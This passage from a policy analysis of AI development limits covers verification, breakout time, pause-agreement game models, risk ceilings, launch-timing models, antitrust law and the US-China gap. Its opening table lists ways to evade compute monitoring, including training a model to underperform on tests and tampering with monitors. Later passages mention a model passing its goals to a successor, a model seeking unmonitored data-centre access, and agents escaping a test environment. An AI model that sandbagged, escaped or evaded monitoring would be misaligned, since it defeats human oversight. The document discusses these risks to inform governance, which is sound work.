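Different kinds of evasion call for different checks:

| Evasion | Check |
|---|---|
| Using undeclared chips | Sales records, satellite images and analysis of power supplies |
| Recording forbidden work as permitted work | Customers' bills, network taps and interviews with staff |
| Splitting a training run among small, unmonitored clusters | Limits on those clusters' memory or size, and a watch for unusual data transfers |
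| Paying another company to generate training data | A ban on buying such data, with checks on large customers |
| Training a model to do badly on tests | Further training to draw out its abilities, and a review of how the company trained it |
| Tampering with monitoring devices | Resident inspectors and cameras |
| Keeping a secret copy of a model | No reliable check |

Nobody has solved the problem of secret copies. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A company that deleted every copy of a model might therefore be unable to prove it. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on just a few. For these reasons, Barnett thinks it is much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control its use afterwards.

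### Why checking gets harder with time

As methods improve, people need less hardware to train a dangerous model, so inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, in three years it will take about 370 at the low estimate and less than one at the high estimate. Chips are also spreading to more countries, and better ways of training across distant sites would let people combine small clusters.

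Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and rates how easily governments could undo each one. They could reverse a refusal to allow inspections. Finding chips that had already spread to unknown owners would be difficult. It would be almost impossible to undo the discovery of more efficient methods or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

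Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now, even if they don't yet want to restrict AI. They could track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also require developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. He argues that governments shouldn't wait for a clear warning, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. This is a good argument for a cheap measure such as a chip registry, but a weaker one for costly restrictions, since the same uncertainty could justify them at almost any time.

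### Breakout time

Inspectors must also find a violation early enough for someone to stop it. Breakout time is how long it would take to go from the permitted capability level to the dangerous one if the limit failed. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the same idea and aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A limit on AI protects people only if breakout time is longer than the time needed to detect a violation and respond.

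Breakout time shortens as models improve, partly because less progress is left to make and partly because better models speed up the remaining research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, but capability reaches the halfway point only after about 15. If top-expert-dominating AI is the dangerous milestone, a limit at the start of the period gives a breakout time of 18 months, and a limit at the halfway point gives about three.

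A pause doesn't preserve breakout time if the supply of chips keeps growing. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a year-long pause. By the same equations, a breakout from the halfway point would then take only about a month and a half.

### How long an agreement could last

Gan uses this model to ask how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause. The leader is six months ahead. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If both pause and the follower then secretly restarts, it has less and less to learn from the leader as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the violation and restart. This window shrinks as compute grows, even though the gap in capability stays the same.

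Gan uses a second part of the model to calculate how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating. Each country gets a value of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if both race. If *q* is the chance that the other side catches a cheat in time and the race resumes, the expected value of cheating is 1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*). This falls to 2.5, the value of cooperating, when *q* is about 32%.

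If monitoring exposes cheating an average of *m* times per month, the chance that it does so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 32% chance, *m* must be about 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the required rate. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs it 27 × *m*, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Monitoring rate needed | Can the agreement hold? |
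|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Gan's agreement stops being worth its cost 18.9 months into the pause, when the window falls below 6.89 months. The pause in AI Futures Project's international plan is longer, at five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends Gan's agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme makes the agreement end earlier, in month 10.9.

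Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would close the six-month gap in 4.4 months if all its progress came from its own research. The two countries could never reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could start one if that cost were halved.

The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with the much higher risks from the model's simulation, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the simulation a leader that restarts on schedule after 36 months still reaches the final milestone first.

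Deterrence is also a low standard for such a dangerous technology. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take a monitoring rate of about 0.19, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

The shrinking of the window is more certain than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth of compute. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the window in Gan's model would stay at 12 months. More efficient methods could still shorten it, as Barnett warns, so a lasting agreement would probably have to restrict some research as well as chips.

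## How fast development should be allowed to go

Inspectors can confirm that a developer is keeping to a speed limit without knowing whether the limit is too high or too low. The right speed depends on what people do with the extra time and on how dangerous the existing models are, because those stay in use during the delay.

### Danger per month and danger per step

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, for example while a company runs a model that might escape its control. Step risk comes from a dangerous transition, such as training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody has seen yet.

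If developers take the same steps more slowly, the risk from the steps themselves (step risk) stays the same, but the risk that builds up over time (state risk) rises because each model is in use for longer. Slowing down lowers the total risk only if somebody uses the time to make the later models safer.

Suppose a developer's current model has a 0.1% chance per month of causing a catastrophe. Its successor would have a 10% chance when the developer first trains and runs it, then 1% a month for six months, or about 16% in all. Waiting six months before training the successor adds 0.6 percentage points of risk from the current model. If safety researchers use those months to halve the successor's risk, they remove about 8 points, far more than the wait adds. If they learn nothing, the wait only adds risk. And if the current model's risk is 2% a month, waiting adds 12 points, which is more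 than the 8 removed by halving the successor's risk.

A month of delay lowers the total risk if it removes more danger from later models than running the current model for another month adds. Delay helps most when the current model is fairly safe, later ones are very dangerous and safety research is productive.

Faster development is sometimes safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner in which society can already build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth shortens this period, and can improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raises near-term danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that a later paper by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell distinguishes risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress.

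### A ceiling on risk

Since speed matters only because of the danger, a government could limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project considers its limit of 1% existential risk per company per month the ideal form of regulation, if governments could carry it out well. Several outside assessors with the same access as an employee would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period. The risk has to be estimated in advance because the disaster could happen only once. The government would average the estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same for every company.

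The figure comes from an example in which the forecasters suppose that an 18-month takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that a risk limit could reduce this to about 40%. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, a 40% chance is about 0.95% a month for each company. But the limit would presumably lengthen the takeoff. Over 30 months, three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk would reach a total risk of about 59%.

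The forecasters admit that a risk ceiling of 1% a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that per hour, for a far worse disaster. They also think even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve. A company might need plans for handling a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for catching a model that tries to get unmonitored access to its data centre. The assessor would also need to believe that managers would follow those plans.

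Under a risk ceiling, companies get credit for safety measures that don't count under a speed limit such as a compute cap. If a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, the best response is to withdraw that model and fix the problem, and under a risk ceiling, doing so can earn the company permission to continue. Companies would also have a reason to agree on an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer. A company with strong evidence of safety could move ahead, which would give everyone more time with capable models that can help with safety research.

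All of this depends on the estimates of takeover risk. The assessors have to agree on what counts as a takeover, which could be anything from a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. By the time the later signs appear, governments may have lost the power to intervene. Existing assessments, such as one by METR, don't quantify the risk.

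Averaging gives a lot of influence to the most worried assessor. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is 1.9%, so the company has to slow down. If it persuades the third assessor that the risk is only 2%, the average falls to 0.9% and it may continue, even though its models haven't changed. Companies would work hard to persuade assessors in this way, and a government could press for a high estimate of a company it disliked. The forecasters worry that a badly run system could also crowd out rules that are harder to game.

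A monthly estimate may also give a company little reason to do research that pays off only in the long run, and it might not include the harm that follows if a competitor steals the model.

### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a maximum delay for every level of capability. The delay is limited because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Both promises depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

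The model covers the period from Automated Coder, where capability *F* is 0, to top-expert-dominating AI, where *F* is 1. Capability grows at the rate

*dF/dt* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

*K* is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is one half, as in the square-root formula for cuts in compute. φ(*F*) is the help researchers get from the company's own models, and it rises tenfold over the period.

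Safety knowledge, *S*, grows according to how much compute safety researchers have:

*dS/dt* = *a* × 0.086 × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s*/0.05)

*s* is the share of compute that goes to safety research, and *y* is the speed of that research relative to its speed at the usual share of 5%. Giving safety researchers all the compute, 20 times their usual amount, raises *y* to only 2.74. *a* is the unknown productivity of safety research, and *a* = 1 is the value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgements.

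The danger per month, or hazard, combines the two kinds of risk and reduces both by the same proportion as knowledge grows:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF/dt*] × *e*^(−*S*)

State hazard, *h*, is the danger per month of running a model of capability *F*. Step hazard, *k*, is the danger per unit of new capability, and multiplying it by the speed of progress also gives a danger per month. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period. A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39, and 40% to about 0.51.

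### Whether both promises are possible

Gan's worked example starts with the AI Futures Project's figures, an 18-month period with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At full speed, half the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, after capability passes the halfway point. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, a rate that would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe if it held for a month.

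Gan sets the productivity of safety research by working backwards from the forecasters' judgement that a risk limit could reduce 75% to 40%. Gan treats the limit as a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute doesn't grow and safety research continues at its usual share. For the pause to have that effect, each month of research must remove 8.3% of the danger of every later model.

The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.84 halvings. If the company uses every chip for safety work, each halving takes 2.94 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

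The deadline allows 12 months of delay beyond the original 18, for a total of 30. If safety research were less than about 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed, even 30 months of full effort wouldn't produce enough protection. A government that can't rule out such low productivity can't honestly promise both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever rule it chooses. With exactly 1% a month for each company, the 17.2 months becomes 19.3 and the minimum productivity becomes 0.64.

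Productivity above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success either, because the calculation leaves no compute for building the more capable models. To find a plan that works, Gan uses a method called "learn, then replay". For the first 12 months, the company stops all capability research, serves no customers and uses all its compute for safety work. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it, instead of 50%, to move at the original pace. The other 87.5% still goes to safety work.

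This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Nobody knows whether another plan could keep both if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level. The plan leaves about a 2% chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity and an 8% chance at 0.69 times that level. The forecasters' estimate for full speed is 75%, but the risk would be higher if safety research were that weak, so comparing 8% with 75% understates the plan's benefit.

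Customers get nothing until month 30. Over five years they lose 13% of the service's value, because the company then returns to its usual allocation and most of the value comes late, when the models are better and chips are plentiful. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the company could keep the same promises with 7.5 months of learning and a five-year loss of 4.1%, but the risk would be 8% instead of 2%. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore greatly benefit customers as well as the government.

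These figures rest on the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project, and on values Gan chose for illustration. The project offered its numbers as examples and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Even the productivity of 1 comes from a guess about how much a risk limit would help, so the 0.57 is a fraction of a guessed value. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10%, far below 75%. But a lower starting risk would not change the required productivity if the ceiling fell in proportion.

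The plan is more sensitive to whether old safety knowledge works on new models. Methods for monitoring written reasoning, for example, may stop working. If half of the old knowledge stops being useful over the period, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07, above the assumed value.

### When to slow down

In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the risk from 75% to 15% if the chips used for capability research are moved to safety. Later pauses help less. If safety research stays at its usual share during a pause, each extra month from about month 16 adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the remaining danger comes from later models.

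The AI Futures Project mostly cares about slowing down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter models can help with the research. Bostrom goes further, and in many versions of his calculations the best strategy is to move quickly to AI that could do nearly everything, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This makes sense only if a company can safely contain a very capable system during the pause, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment before any release. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

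Gan tests the case for waiting by assuming that safety research triples in productivity as models improve and that half of the early knowledge is lost. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves to month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% if the pause starts immediately. Starting immediately adds only three percentage points of risk if these assumptions are right, so uncertainty about them is a weak reason to wait.

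Dates are harder to choose, because nobody knows when the 18 months will begin. The forecasters are confident that aggressive slowing would be good from roughly Automated Coder onwards, and their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting today would clearly help, while others expect it to be neutral or slightly good. They all support trying out a moderate limit now, so that governments and companies know how to run a stricter one. If everyone waits for Automated Coder, AI may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that this one has been reached.

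### When delay raises the danger

Gan also considers the case where safety research produces nothing. Compute floors that delay development by a year then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. A waiting period that causes the same delay raises it more, by 16.8 points, because it slows research most near the end, when running the current model is most dangerous.

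A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it. The company waits with a fairly safe model while its compute grows, then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit disappears if the pause starts after about month 13.

That result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, so a jump in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. This is hard to believe, because people need time to test a new model and notice when something is wrong, and an overhang takes that time away. Gan, crediting Trammell and Aschenbrenner, notes that faster progress after a pause could add risk if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed. The case for a pause should therefore rest on what safety researchers will do during it.

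### Fixing the speed or fixing the risk

"Prices vs. Quantities", a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, compares taxes with caps. A tax on pollution leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a cap leaves the cost of compliance uncertain.

Gan sees a similar choice for AI. A compute floor or a waiting period fixes when new capabilities arrive, so the danger depends on how productive safety research is. A risk ceiling fixes the monthly danger, so the delay depends on that productivity instead. A ceiling that requires 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity would require 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

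The difference also affects who benefits from breakthroughs in safety research. A breakthrough makes everyone safer if the speed of development is fixed, but under a ceiling on monthly danger, the company can use it to go faster, and the danger may stay where it was.

Gan compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and where the danger comes from. Each rule causes 12 months of delay, except the safety floor, which causes none. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% under all ten sets.

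| Rule | Fall in risk in the main case | Worst of the ten cases | Best of the ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors for customers and safety | 59 points | 15 points | 71 points |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | 55 points | 21 points | 68 points |
| Safety floor, with chips taken from customers | 29 points | 7 points | 44 points |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | 12 points | 6 points | 17 points |
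| Risk ceiling | 11 points | Rises by 25 points | 74 points |
| Waiting period for models used in research | 7 points | Rises by 12 points | 36 points |

The rules that move many chips to safety research early do best across these cases. In the main case, the ceiling leaves a surprisingly high risk of about 65%. Gan assumes here that the company runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down just enough to stay there. "Learn, then replay" keeps the same ceiling and deadline but leaves a risk of about 2%. So among companies that obey the ceiling, one that prepares early can be far safer than one that does the minimum.

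A low monthly risk can still add up to a large total. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than the 75% at full speed. When safety research is weak, a company that keeps to the ceiling takes years longer, so its total risk may rise. Gan mentions one solution, a budget for the total hazard over the whole period. This would limit the probability directly, although assessors would still have to estimate how much of the budget a company had used.

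The comparison also depends on holding the full-speed risk at 75%. If safety research is half as productive and the models are just as dangerous as before, the risk of catastrophe is 94% at full speed and 88% with the ceiling. The delay is then almost 33 months, far past the deadline, which is also missed when the full-speed risk is held at 75% and safety research is weak.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

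A government could also set the speed for now and revise it as evidence comes in. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company whose technology may turn out good or bad. People can learn about the technology by scaling it up or by waiting at the current scale. Scaling up teaches them more about what the technology does but, unlike waiting, can't be undone. The drawback of waiting is that it delays the benefits.

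A small example shows the value of waiting. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good, and each year at full scale brings society a benefit of 1 if it is good or a loss of 3 if it is bad. People will know which it is after one year, even if nobody scales it up. Scaling up now for two years has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4. Waiting a year and scaling up only if the news is good has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Society should wait, although scaling up immediately would be better than never scaling up.

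If the company gets the full benefit but bears only a third of the harm, scaling up now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 to it, so it won't wait unless someone forces it to. An adaptive speed limit would forbid scaling up in the first year and lift the ban in the second if the news was good.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best worst-case result when the regulator sets a hard maximum at the development path it would choose, on its own information, if it controlled the technology directly, with no tax below that maximum. This holds whatever the company privately knows and however strongly it favours gains over harms. A company keener than society to go ahead will stay below the limit only when it has a good reason to hold back, and society gains from that too.

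They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule among those with the best worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A harsh rule is weak if companies expect the regulator to drop it, because they will plan for its end. The main results are about learning whether a technology is dangerous, but the authors say these results still hold if extra time also lets people make a dangerous technology safe.

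Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considers limits on the total amount of research rather than its speed. It recommends a fixed tax up to a hard quota. When the regulator can learn too, it recommends changing the quota as the regulator's beliefs change.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proofs don't give a number for the limit, and their paper leaves open who should set it and how to enforce it. The regulator still has to know the likely benefits and harms, and the model has only one company, so it leaves out competition. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, since larger models taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They published that view in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

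### Whose lives count

The acceptable level of risk also depends on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing and counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below about 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40.

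The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay. In a simplified version of the calculation, the risk falls by the same proportion every year as safety research advances, and people care equally about early and late years of life. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Starting from a 50% risk, this gives:

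| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, because the risk soon becomes small. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest delays. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the delay, but can shorten it if life would be much better after a successful launch.

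Counting future generations changes the answer far more. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. As Bostrom describes the result, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from those other dangers. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year and the AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, society should wait until the AI risk is about 0.9%, which takes 38 years instead of nine.

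Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He points out that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A developer that thinks this way may respond to better safety methods by launching sooner, so spreading those methods might not always make the world safer.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent under present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic expects people to use Bostrom's calculation as vague support for acceleration, although it assumes away almost all of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, but that this view might form part of a more plausible one.

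## What a limit does to rivals

The main objection to limits is that a developer who waits for better safety methods loses ground to less careful rivals, who may then launch the same dangerous technology first.

### The race as a game

Suppose developers A and B are equally advanced, and each must choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for A on an invented scale. The same numbers apply to B, with the roles reversed.

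| What B does | A slows down | A races, no limit | A races, binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Races | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a limit, A gets one more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does. If B slows down, A wins the market by racing, and if B races, A avoids falling behind. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

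The last column adds a limit that takes 2 points from anyone who races, for example through fines. Slowing down is now better for A whatever B does. Any expected penalty above 1 point has this effect, so if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be above 2 points.

The payoffs change if the developers are afraid of what they are building. Suppose winning alone is worth only 2.5 to A, because a hurried project might end in a disaster that hits the winner too. A then prefers to slow down as long as B does, even without a penalty. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above two thirds, so it needs a way to check on B.

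Anthropic's public position fits this second game. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. But Felstead points out that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. A developer that believes this will put a very low value on a rival's win.

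AI Futures Project suggests that companies could also reduce risk in small matching steps if they all trusted the same outside assessments. It calls this very fragile, because if one company defected, they could all go back to racing.

### What a lone pause costs a company

Rodriguez says that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win over its customers, investors and best researchers. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month on it. If a competitor had AI that could do all of its research, it might make several months' worth of progress in that time. A company that pauses alone would therefore lose more ground as the danger grows.

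Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has said that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their standards. Companies outside AI face this kind of competitive pressure too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

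Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced a six-week delay, according to a CNBC report cited by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, though one day's share price is weak evidence. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei thinks restraint can spread without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This probably works best for practices that rivals can copy without giving up much, unlike a long delay.

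### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

If pausing alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, it could agree with its rivals to pause together, but that agreement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to restrict output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

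Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of the scheme proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*. If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, the risk is low because the companies have no agreement. A formal promise to pause together carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests models and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The things that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

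A safety motive may not help in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, advises that courts view a plan to slow down collectively very differently from a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

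On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies behind them. They say the chief executives' public agreement with Amodei's September essay amounted to an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They object to companies slowing down by agreement, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

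Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

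Officials are sceptical of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in a speech in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, thinks existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and has offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. That policy would be a good template for sharing the details of a model's escape, but it doesn't cover agreements about how fast to develop models or when to release them.

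Some lawyers think a pause could survive an antitrust challenge. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate joint project. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* presents his view alongside a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required, which cost them about $1 billion. Companies that write a common safety standard should therefore leave each other free to exceed it.

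A law would remove most of the antitrust risk. If Congress required developers to stop at a given threshold, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy, as Felstead says. A promise by federal agencies not to prosecute would protect companies much less, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Whether leading companies want limits for their own benefit

Critics are also suspicious of the limits themselves. Clubic reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wants a pretext for a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says regulation made for laboratories that can afford many lawyers lets them write the rules and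 shut everyone else out.

The charge that limits serve the leader is strongest against rules that slow everyone in proportion. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a law halves every company's speed. The follower now needs 12 months to reach the leader's current position. The leader can sell the best model for longer, spend less on training its successor and stop worrying that a rival will suddenly catch up. It might therefore support the law even if it thought AI was perfectly safe.

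Amodei replies that it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups, which are among its most important customers. He says Anthropic also proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that protects smaller companies in California's SB 53. The law he now wants would apply only to frontier companies. According to Diario TI, it would leave them liable for harm they cause and let states set stricter rules.

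A revenue threshold answers the complaint about start-ups better than the complaint about close rivals. It doesn't help Meta, for example, which is large enough to fall under the law but may be behind the leaders. A fixed compute cap for each company would help Meta by holding back only the leaders. If the leaders supported such a cap, it would be hard to accuse them of protecting their position.

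Whether a limit is a good idea doesn't depend on the motives of the people calling for it. The blogger Alberto points out that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it, and thinks he is mostly honest. Even if he weren't, a limit could still protect the public. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to refuse companies a broad exemption and to have somebody else write the rules, but not to go without rules.

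### How far ahead the United States is

A US law can bind every American company, but Chinese developers could keep racing. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from following American work.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk combined existing estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones and how much Chinese laboratories gain by following. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress calculated that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should be worth about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

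ChinaTalk concludes that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be about 13 to 14 if it couldn't follow closely. The calculation matches the observed gap well, but there is little direct evidence about how much distillation helps, so the match may be partly luck.

Following is easier than leading because the leader has already found out what works. A follower can skip the leader's failed experiments, copy proven ways to save compute and buy the same training data a few months later for much less money. It can also learn from blog posts, gossip or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories make up for having fewer chips by being more inventive, since laboratories with more compute can try more ideas.

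AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 to 14 months measures how far behind China would be in a different scenario, where American companies continued at full speed and China had to develop AI without following them. In a halt, China could still learn from existing American models, but it would have less left to learn as it caught up.

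The forecasters' figures suggest that the United States could slow down for a while without losing much of its lead. If China needs 12 months to cover a 6-month lead, it moves at an average of half the normal American speed, so the United States could slow to about half speed. If China needed the same 12 months to cover a 4-month lead, the United States could slow to about a third of its normal speed, and with an 8-month lead, to about two thirds.

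tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be during a slowdown. They separate China's home-grown capability, which comes from its own chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. A slowdown reduces the second kind but has little direct effect on the first.

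### What each kind of limit does to the lead

ChinaTalk considers two scenarios. In the first, the United States restricts inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in research. ChinaTalk finds that the United States would then lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

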